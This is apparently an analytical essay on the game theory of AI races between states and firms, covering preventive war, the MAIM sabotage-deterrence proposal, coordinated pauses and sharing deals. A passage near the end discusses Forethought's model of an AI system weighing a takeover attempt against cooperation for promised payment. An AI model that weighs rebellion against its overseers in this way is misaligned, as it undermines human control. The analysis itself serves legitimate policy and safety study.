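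So whether caution restrains a laggard depends on what it thinks the leader will do after winning. The laggard's government may also have its own motives for war. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the prize, each country has an even chance of winning, and the faction must give its domestic rivals a tenth of whatever the country holds. If a victorious war would raise the faction's chance of keeping power from 50% to 90%, it would need about 74% of the prize to accept peace. The other country would give up at most 55%, so they fight, although each country as a whole would prefer a deal.

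### A sudden shift in an AI race

A small lead in military AI might not alarm rivals much. Shulman and Armstrong expect a state slightly behind in drones, for example, could still deter or defend against the leader with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worry more about the point when AI speeds up its own development and a lead of months becomes a huge technological gap. A lagging state's chance of winning a war might hold steady for years and then suddenly collapse, which is the kind of large, rapid shift that causes war in Powell's models.

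The laggard also couldn't count on punishing the leader later. Shulman and Armstrong note that states can punish a breach of a nuclear arms treaty after the fact, but a state that secretly used AI to accelerate its research might become too strong for sanctions to matter. The leader would then be in the second period of the two-period case, with no reason to keep its promise.

In Katzke and Futerman's account, a rival might see the leader's project as a threat to its survival if superintelligence could remove the rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. It might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. An all-out attack would invite nuclear retaliation, which could be as bad for the rival as losing the race. The rival might therefore try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope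 that the war would not escalate.

They name three conditions under which the United States could avoid a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have little reason to race them. It might hide its progress, although the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning. The race would then have to be very close, leaving the leader no time to spend on safety.

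This list seems too short, because a rival could understand the danger and still find an attack more dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman answer that a limited attack might look safer. They also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game shows that people in the laggard's position naturally think of attacking, but players in a war game don't risk a nuclear war by doing so.

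Good security protects the leader's work from spies, but it makes an attack more tempting to rivals that might otherwise have kept up by stealing that work. Tight security may also concentrate the project in a few places, where one strike could do more damage.

### When the leader can attack first

The leader may have weapons of its own and may be able to use them sooner. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this for AI agents that seek power. Each agent can attack, defend itself or pursue other goals. A successful attack permanently disables a rival, and a completed defence blocks later attacks.

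The outcome depends on three lengths of time. If the laggard starts L days after the leader, an attack takes A days to prepare and a defence takes D days, the leader's attack succeeds when

A < L + D.

The laggard starts later, so its own attack on a leader that is defending itself succeeds only when

A + L < D.

With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3, the laggard would have no chance against the leader. Even when the lag is shorter, a laggard that prepares an attack leaves itself undefended, and the leader may strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the laggard is unlikely to attack unless it is very confident that the leader won't. The leader will usually attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty.

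This contradicts the claim that laggards attack leaders, but the model leaves out weapons that states already have, such as China's and Russia's missiles. Its agents can't attack until they have developed far enough, so the laggard always gets its weapons late. If a laggard can use its existing weapons, being behind in AI doesn't delay its attack, and the leader may be most exposed just before its new technology is ready.

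The model also suggests that the leader's risk aversion could invite an attack. The laggard holds back mainly because it fears the leader will strike first. If everyone knows the leader is too cautious to do so, that fear disappears, although the laggard still needs an attack that works.

An advantage from striking first can make peace unstable even when neither side is gaining power. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In his model, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. Suppose each side would lose 10% of that value, and the leader would win 80% of the time by striking first but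 55% of the time after being struck. Striking first raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which exceeds the combined losses of 20%, so no peaceful division is stable. Fearon doubts that such pressure often causes war by itself, because the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and lived in peace.

In a race with more than two competitors, an attacker must choose whom to attack. In a standard game theory puzzle, three people who hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time fight a duel. They draw lots for the order and take turns shooting until only one is alive, and anyone may miss on purpose. The best and second-best shots aim at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous enemy. The worst shot fires into the air until one of them is dead, then takes the first shot at the survivor. The worst shot wins 52% of the time, the best 30% and the second-best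 18%.

By this logic, the leader and the runner-up in a race have the most reason to attack each other, and a distant third does better to let them fight. Waiting helps the third competitor only if it survives long enough to benefit. If the leader's technology would let it disarm everyone at once, waiting would be as dangerous for the third competitor as for the runner-up. Real competitors can also choose peace, which the puzzle doesn't allow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect additional rivals to make all the agents more defensive, because an attacker would have to defeat all the others to win.

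### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons provide the closest historical test, because states have repeatedly attacked one another's nuclear facilities to prevent a future shift in power. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked such facilities or seriously considered it. It found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had previously fought the target, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. This fits the idea that a state attacks when it fears what a rival will do with its new power.

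The attackers were mostly ahead of their targets, however. The table lists some well-known attacks, including later ones.

| Attack | Attacker's nuclear position |
|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1943 | Ahead, but feared being behind |
| Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Neither side had a bomb |
| Israel on the same reactor, 1981 | Ahead |
| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr reactors, 1984–88 | Neither side had a bomb |
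| United States on Iraqi facilities, 1991 | Ahead |
| Iraq on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | Behind |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Ahead |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Ahead |

Only Iraq's missile attack on Dimona was clearly a case of a laggard attacking a leader. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already losing a war at the time. The Allied attacks in Norway had a similar motive, because the Allies thought that Germany might build a bomb first.

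Israel fought a twelve-day war against Iran in June 2025 to stop it from developing nuclear weapons, and the United States joined in. Israeli officials called their strikes pre-emptive, but "preventive" is more accurate because there was no sign that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons, including an imminent Iranian threat, the nuclear programme and regime change, so this war is a less clear example of prevention.

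Fearon's model can explain these cases. In it, the side whose power is about to decline attacks, and that side may still be far ahead. Israel had much more military power than Iraq in 1981, but an Iraqi bomb would have reduced its advantage. In a race to build advanced AI, the leader is both ahead and gaining, so an attacker would have to strike a rival that is already strong. The nuclear cases support the claim that states attack to prevent a shift in power, but they provide very little evidence that weaker states attack stronger ones for that reason.

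In the nuclear race, the Soviet Union was the main laggard, but it did not attack the United States. It used spies to learn about the American project and built its own bomb by 1949. It had good reason to think its disadvantage was temporary. An AI laggard that expected its disadvantage to be permanent would have a stronger reason to attack.

The leader in that race did think about attacking. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a separate cause of war, in which a state fights once to try to eliminate a threat rather than pay for defence forever. By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

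### Whether an attack is worth the risk

An AI project is harder to destroy than a nuclear reactor, which is a large building in a known place. The leader can keep copies of its models in several countries and move its work to other data centres. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again within nine months, which suggests that an attack might only delay the leader.

An attack that only delays the leader is worth much less than the war in the two-period case, where the winner keeps everything. Suppose the laggard has half the prize now and expects nothing later. If a strike reduces its payoff by 0.1 and has a 60% chance of preserving its half for another period, its expected total is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7. The leader could prevent this attack by offering 0.7 of the prize now, without promising anything later.

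Rivals would also struggle to surprise the leader. The leader would watch for missiles and troop movements, and if it saw an attack coming it could move its work, strengthen its defences or strike first. Some strategists see the threat of sabotage as a way to deter a leader without going to war, and cyberattacks are easier to hide than missiles or troops. But one large enough to end a national project would probably leave little doubt about who was responsible.

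The prospect of retaliation may be the strongest reason not to attack. In the two-period case, a laggard whose chance of winning will fall to 0.1 attacks only if it expects less than 0.2 of harm from war. If war's other harms already come to 0.1, and nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing the whole prize in both periods, a 0.5% chance of nuclear war adds another 0.1, which is enough to deter the attack. This assumes that living under the leader's control would be no worse than getting none of the prize. A government that expects the leader to destroy it might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war, because not attacking would also be disastrous.

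Rivals also have to believe that the leader would retaliate, and the leader's caution could hurt it most by making them doubt this. Suppose that a limited strike lowers the leader's expected outcome from 1,800 units to 1,000, and that retaliating would restore its position but might cause a disaster that leaves it with 1. The leader would then accept the same maximum risk of disaster as when it chose between 1,800 and an equal split. At γ = 2, it would not retaliate if the chance of disaster was above about 1 in 2,250. A laggard that knew this might expect a limited strike to go unpunished.

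A rival that expects a cautious leader not to retaliate could easily be wrong. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight a costly war over one dispute because giving way would encourage challenges elsewhere. A leader with several rivals has the same reason to retaliate, and a cautious leader may feel that reason more strongly if it thinks the next attack could ruin it.

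## When rivals can force the leader to stop

Rivals may not have to attack the leader if it expects an attack and stops first. If every side can stop the others this way, the result may be a *deadlock*, in which nobody completes the technology. A deadlock can also arise without threats if every side fears the technology itself and would rather stop than continue, provided that the others stop too. In that case, the leader has to trust its rivals to stop.

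### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a deadlock of mutual threats between states, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As IAPS summarises the argument, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, so they would use force to prevent it. If each power expects the others to respond this way, none will seriously try to develop superintelligence alone.

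The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that the two work differently. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because the risk of losing the project can deter the leader no matter who is responsible.

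The proposal includes a series of escalating responses, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes in some detail. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI.) Rivals would begin with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. After each step, the leader has a chance to back down, and rivals can see whether that measure was enough before trying a harsher one.

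Rivals also need to see when the leader is getting close. The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. Hendrycks expects this to take months and to be visible from outside. States could rely on espionage at first and later agree to inspections of data centres and checks on the location of advanced chips.

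Finally, the leader has to believe the threat. In MIRI's terms, the rival needs the *capability* to carry it out and the *will* to do so despite the harm to itself. The will depends on how much risk of war each side would accept.

### When the threat would work

Suppose that the leader holds 1 unit, completing the technology would bring it 1,800, and a war would leave it with 0.01. If it stops, its rivals stop too and it keeps its 1 unit. Let q be the chance that continuing leads to war. The leader continues if

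(1 − q) × u(1,800) + q × u(0.01) > u(1).

With linear utility, the leader continues if the chance of war is below about 99.9%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 62%, because success would add 7.50 to the leader's utility and war would subtract 4.61. With greater risk aversion (γ = 2), success would add just under 1 and war would subtract 99, so the limit falls to 1%.

Diminishing marginal value alone therefore does not produce deadlock, since a leader with logarithmic utility still goes ahead even when war is more likely than not. Strong risk aversion does produce deadlock, mainly because utility falls so steeply below what the leader already has. At γ = 2, cutting the prize from 1,800 units to 10 lowers the highest chance of war the leader would accept only from 1% to 0.9%. The severity of the war has a much larger effect. If war left the leader with half a unit, the leader would accept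 a chance of war of up to 50%.

The outcome also depends on whether the rival chooses to stop the leader. In the running example, the rival would have no reason to do so, because it would end up with 200 units if the leader succeeded, far more than the 1 it has now. MAIM assumes that rivals expect something much worse. Suppose the rival still has 1 unit but expects to be left with 0.1 if the leader succeeds. The table compares the two sides' limits.

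| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of war the leader accepts to finish | 99.9% | 62% | 1% |
| Highest chance of war the laggard accepts to stop it | 91% | 50% | 9% |

At γ = 2, the laggard is willing to create more risk than the leader will bear, but with logarithmic utility the laggard would back down first. The laggard's limit on risk passes the leader's when γ reaches about 1.14. A laggard that expected the leader's success to be as bad for it as a war would again accept any risk.

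Sabotage that doesn't lead to war is a much weaker threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a leader loses its programme just as surely by stopping as by being sabotaged. Suppose the leader loses a tenth of what it has if the project fails. Even at γ = 2, it would start the project if the chance of sabotage was as high as 90%.

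MIRI suggests that risk aversion could strengthen MAIM, because cautious leaders may be unwilling to risk losing a huge investment or setting off an escalation. On these numbers, nearly all the deterrence comes from the fear of escalation. Sabotage adds to it by making success less likely, so the leader has less reason to risk a war. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project without a war, the highest chance of war the leader accepts falls from 62% to about 31% with logarithmic utility, and from 1% to about 0.4% at γ = 2.

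MIRI reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing *deterrence by denial*, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens it with wider harm. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but if sabotage only delays a project, rivals will also have to threaten punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would alert everyone else to its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue if it expected such a response. That depends on how the state's leaders feel about the risk of war, and the table shows that their attitude can change the answer completely.

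### Red lines and hidden progress

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because it has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI development has no equivalent. MIRI expects the automation of AI research to increase smoothly, so a leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. Even the developers find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do. A red line at fully automated research would leave rivals very little time to act, while an earlier one would prohibit a lot of ordinary AI work.

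Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". The cyberattack comparison is somewhat weak, though, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but the month when AI systems take over most of a laboratory's research may go unnoticed. A leader with γ = 2 would probably stay well away from a vague line, but one with logarithmic utility might test it.

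The speed of the final stage is also in dispute. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years.

MIRI adds that the plan for monitoring is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threats of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish an activity it can't yet detect. It might have to threaten other assets first, which would look more like blackmail than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already have reason to spy on rival projects. That gives monitoring a starting point, but if a laboratory doesn't know how close it is to the red line, a spy might not find out either.

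### Protected projects and the risk of war

MIRI expects that sabotage, like a physical attack, would only delay a well-run project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and an attack would probably miss much of the equipment. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI discusses, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. This is weak evidence, since players follow the designers' assumptions, but it suggests that the race could slow down rather than reach a deadlock.

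MAIM's supporters argue that leading AI projects are unusually exposed. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and they depend on a few fragile supply chains for the best chips. Protecting all of this would take time and put the leader at a competitive disadvantage. MAIM's supporters also ask states not to strengthen their defences in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

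In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an awkward security requirement. A project's security has to be strong enough to keep its work from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to follow its progress and sabotage it. A cautious leader might have good reasons to accept some exposure, but it would be hard to build defences that stop only private groups.

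Escalation is probably the most serious objection to MAIM. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold argues that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They think a ladder of responses and regular talks about red lines would make this less likely.

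A race would be dangerous without MAIM, but this doesn't show that organised threats make it safer. Talks may prevent misunderstandings, but preparing for sabotage gives each side more to fear. Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage threats would carry a high risk of war, as high as if the United States raced for global control. But they expect a lower risk of losing control of AI, because development would be slower. A leader that mainly fears war and one that mainly fears losing control of AI could therefore disagree about whether such a deadlock is worth having.

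### Stopping because the technology is dangerous

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* starts from these remarks and examines why companies that would like to stop together might fail to do so.

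In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end all profits at any moment. The chance of this, called the *hazard*, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both stop, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

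When the hazard is low, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the hazard is high, the firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops, because stopping alone would cost it profits without ending the danger.

Suppose that each firm can see immediately when the other stops. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it continued while an equally advanced rival stood still. Once the hazard has risen to a, no firm would continue against a rival that had stopped. Each knows that the other would follow if it stopped, so neither goes beyond that point. If the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at rate κ, the firms stop no later than

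T = (1/κ) × log(a/λ₀).

The starting hazard appears in this formula only inside a logarithm, while the whole expression is divided by the hazard's growth rate. The table starts with one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, in which a is 0.8, and then halves each quantity in turn. It assumes that both firms continue to the limit.

| Starting hazard | Growth rate | Firms stop at | Chance of disaster by then |
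|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 95% |

Halving the starting hazard lets the firms go about 50% farther, while halving its growth rate lets them go twice as far. But the starting level has the greater effect when it is already more than half of a. If the hazard didn't grow at all, the firms would stop immediately if it was 0.8 or more and otherwise never stop. A hazard that grows slowly can be worse in total because the firms have no reason to stop until they have been exposed to it for a long time.

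Competition makes the problem worse. In the first case, a firm whose rival never started would stop at about 1.9, when the chance of disaster is 44%.

All of these firms are risk-neutral, so this kind of deadlock doesn't depend on risk aversion, but risk aversion can bring it about sooner. If both firms had square-root utility from their profits at each moment, a would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. They would then stop by about 1.7 instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 78% to 39%.

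If the leader alone were this cautious and stopped at 1.7, its risk-neutral rival would continue to about 2.7. The chance of disaster would be 61%, and the leader would be left with about 28% of the combined prize in the model's contest for shares. The leader's caution would make everyone somewhat safer, but the leader would lose its lead.

Another example, from the first version of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, fits the idea that a rich leader has less to gain. Two firms use the technology to reduce their production costs, which start at 1, and no customer would pay more than 5. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the firms stop by about 0.59. If that price limit rises to 9, both firms stop immediately, because they already earn so much on each sale that cutting costs further adds proportionally little to their profits.

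### When stopping takes time to notice

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then makes no progress while its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if each could immediately see what the other was doing.

The acceptable delay in news can be surprisingly long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, with a constant hazard of 1, racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Disaster would usually come long before the news, but racing is worth so little that even a small chance of ending it is attractive. With a hazard of 0.6 and everything else unchanged, the limit would be 7 units.

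When news arrives faster, stopping becomes worthwhile, but each firm would still rather stop second. Waiting lets it gain a little more ground and confirm that its rival has stopped. The firms therefore overshoot the point where both would like to stop. With fast enough monitoring, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

Doubts about whether the rival is willing to stop can do more harm. Suppose that, in Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can still stop together, although they may also race for ever. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race. If it takes less than about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

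Faster news breaks the agreement at first because a firm loses little by waiting to stop. It can keep racing for a short time, check whether its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself. Once news is very fast, a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow before much damage is done. Gradually improving monitoring can therefore make restraint harder before making it easier.

### Pausing while safety catches up

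In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and several other industry leaders supported him. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of slowdown. Each firm can change its speed at any time and can restart after a pause. Safety advances at a constant rate, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. A firm that pauses too late therefore faces some danger until safety catches up.

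The result depends on the *effective hazard*, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing as attractive as it is under the actual hazard, which may grow. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and slowing down are stable, much as in the "Trust" world of Roussel and colleagues' model. Above 1, slowing down remains stable but permanent racing doesn't.

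Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard that grows as firms get further ahead of safety also favours restraint, especially among patient firms, which care more about danger later in the race. With a constant hazard, patience does not affect the boundaries.

Secrecy again makes agreement harder. If firms revealed a new model only when they released it, one firm could race in private while its rival kept to the agreed pace, and gain a lasting lead before the rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay before release at which firms can still sustain a slowdown. The table applies them to the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety.

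| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

A firm is tempted to cheat on a slowdown when the danger is modest and secrecy lasts long enough to build a useful lead. When the danger is great enough, the firm wouldn't gain by cheating even if nobody ever noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to report on unreleased models. This would make a slowdown easier to sustain, but both firms racing would still be an equilibrium as long as cheating took any time to detect.

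### How long deadlock lasts and who benefits

A deadlock based on threats lasts only while every important project stays visible and vulnerable. Barnett and Scher think both conditions probably hold while leading projects need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Even a 5% chance each year that some project escaped detection would add up to a 64% chance of at least one escape within 20 years.

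The standoff is also dangerous. Suppose it carries a 0.2% chance of war each year and the leader expects it to last ten years. At γ = 2, the leader would accept up to about a 3% chance of war to finish the technology now, compared with 1% if waiting were safe. So even a very cautious leader may break a standoff that it thinks will eventually fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will last only for some years, until states can replace it with a more stable system based on verification. Barnett and Scher also consider a move from sabotage threats to an international agreement that could halt AI development. MIRI would rather place red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily, but such early limits would hold back advanced AI as a whole and delay some of its benefits. MIRI also doubts that either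 the United States or China would be content with inferiority, so each would have a reason to test the limits.

Fear of the technology may produce a longer deadlock, but the models don't establish this. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, so the deadlock is permanent. Real companies can usually resume work, and they would be tempted to if safety improved or they began to distrust a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can resume but slow down again to match progress in safety, so the technology keeps advancing.

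Deadlock often favours the laggard. In the running example, stopping at 1 unit means the leader gives up 1,799 units and the laggard only 199. If the laggard expected the leader to crush it, the laggard clearly gains from deadlock. But the leader can do better when everyone freezes in place, as in *Racing to Ruin*, because its more advanced technology keeps earning it more.

But a pause may not preserve the leader's advantage. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing, and both slow down once they are level. In one example, the leader starts 0.1 units ahead and loses that lead after 0.2 units of time. The leader accepts this because the follower will also slow down once it has caught up. If the follower were never going to slow down, the leader would earn about 1.5% more by racing than by waiting.

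Even the side that wins a deadlock may gain little, because both sides keep their 1 unit and nobody produces the 2,000 units that the technology could have made.

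## When the leader does better by sharing

Instead of accepting a deadlock, the leader could finish the technology and give its rivals enough of a stake in it that they prefer not to interfere.

The leader might share benefits, knowledge or control. Sharing *benefits* means giving rivals money, goods or services while keeping the technology itself. Sharing *knowledge* means teaching rivals how some of the technology works, so that they can use it without the leader. Sharing *control* means giving rivals a say in how anyone uses the technology, perhaps through a joint agency. Benefits may satisfy a rival that wants to be richer. A rival that fears conquest will probably want knowledge or control, because the leader could stop providing benefits at any time.

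### The smallest offer that prevents an attack

Suppose that an attack has a 30% chance of winning the laggard 1,000 units and that failure leaves it with 1. If the laggard fully trusts the leader to pay x units, it accepts when

u(x) ≥ 0.3 × u(1,000) + 0.7 × u(1).

A risk-neutral laggard needs about 301 units, or 15% of the 2,000. With logarithmic utility it needs 7.9 units (0.4%), and at γ = 2 it needs 1.43 (0.07%). An unopposed leader would leave the laggard 200 units anyway, which is more than enough in the last two cases, so only the risk-neutral laggard needs an extra payment, of about 101 units.

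A bigger prize for the attacker doesn't always raise the price. If a successful attack won a million units instead of 1,000, the risk-neutral laggard would want about 300,000 units, and the laggard with logarithmic utility would want about 63. At γ = 2 the price would still be 1.43, because the utility of 1,000 units is already very close to the upper limit.

Risk aversion among laggards therefore protects the leader, unless the laggards expect to be subjugated. A laggard that expected to end up with 1 unit if it waited would attack at any value of γ, unless the leader promised it a share and it believed the promise.

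The leader would usually give up much more than the smallest offer if it had to. Suppose it gets 1 unit if an attack succeeds and 1,800 otherwise. To avoid the attack, a risk-neutral leader would accept as little as 1,260 units, one with logarithmic utility 190, and one with γ = 2 only 3.3. So the leader can limit itself to the smallest offer only if the laggard must take it or leave it. If the two sides bargain and reach the Nash solution, the laggard gets about 520 units when both are risk-neutral and about 624 when both have logarithmic utility. A cautious laggard would settle for 8 units, but it may be able to get far more from a leader that is also cautious.

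### When the laggard doubts the offer

Now suppose the laggard isn't sure the leader will pay, and would be left with 1 unit if the leader broke its promise. The table shows the smallest offer that would prevent the same attack.

| Laggard's confidence in payment | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 301 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 600 | 63 | 2.5 |
| 31% | 968 | 800 | 30 |
| 25% | 1,200 | more than 2,000 | no offer is enough |

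At γ = 2, no offer works unless the laggard thinks payment is at least about as likely as a successful attack. A risk-neutral laggard requires a larger offer, but the leader can make up for the laggard's distrust by offering more, until its confidence that it will be paid falls to about 15%. Risk aversion therefore reduces the offer needed to keep the peace, but makes it harder to win over a laggard that doesn't trust the leader.

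Distrust matters even more if a broken promise would leave the laggard worse off than a failed attack. If the leader might take the payment back and reduce the laggard to 0.1 units, a laggard with γ = 2 would have to be about 93% sure of payment to accept, whatever the size of the offer.

Forethought uses the same algebra for a different conflict. The challenger in its example is an AI system that might try to take over from humans, not a rival state, and the humans are in the leader's position. The AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of an arbitrarily large fortune and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars as promised. It cooperates if

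0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true when x is about $394. If the AI thought payment was 60% likely, about $180 would be enough. If it thought payment was no more than 50% likely, no sum would work. For the same reason, an outsider could not bribe this AI with the whole universe if it thought the outsider only 50% likely to pay.

Forethought is fairly optimistic that developers could earn this trust. They could pay AI systems real money during training and afterwards, build up a long record of paying, and set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to honour reasonable requests. The payments would be so small that a capable AI would see that developers gain little by cheating. But developers control nearly everything the AI sees, and many people will make it fake offers. Forethought also accepts that payment would not restrain an AI that was almost certain of taking over.

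Only some of this applies to states. A leading state would also lose little by giving up a small share, and a rival government has its own sources of information. But no state has a record of sharing the gains from a technology that could let it dominate the others. The leader also cannot choose its rival's attitude to risk, as Forethought hopes developers can do when they train an AI. And unlike the AI in Forethought's example, a laggard with constant *relative* risk aversion becomes more willing to take a gamble of a given size as it gets richer, so generous payments might eventually make it more dangerous.

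### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

A leader that pays its rival not to compete may stop paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests sharing knowledge with the rival instead.

In their model, two states build up basic AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any discovery might be the one that produces "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. In each period a state chooses whether to do research, which costs money and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. The more advanced state can then give the other some of its knowledge.

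Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing, or the laggard gives up if it is too far behind. The deal makes the leader certain to finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new discoveries.

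Whether both sides accept a deal depends on the gap between them and on how valuable each basic discovery is. When basic discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even if the leader shares nothing with it. When they are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. The leader may still share with a distant laggard if that laggard's accidents would do enough harm. Otherwise the leader shares only with a rival close enough to threaten it, and the rival accepts only if it is far enough behind to prefer a share to trying to win. When basic discoveries are worth too much, the two can't reach a deal, whatever the gap.

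In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, both sides accept a sharing deal only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader does. Losing the race lowers a side's payoff by 4 per period in this case. If it lowers the payoff by only 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap. The payoffs have no curvature, so the leader's greater willingness to share comes from the size of the loss, not from risk aversion.

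Payments often fail in the model because the gap keeps growing. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. When it is four behind, the laggard knows the payments may end after the next discovery, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, which makes the laggard race at three, and so on back to the beginning. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the last payments before the cut-off continue for a long time. In some other cases, payments work but knowledge sharing doesn't.

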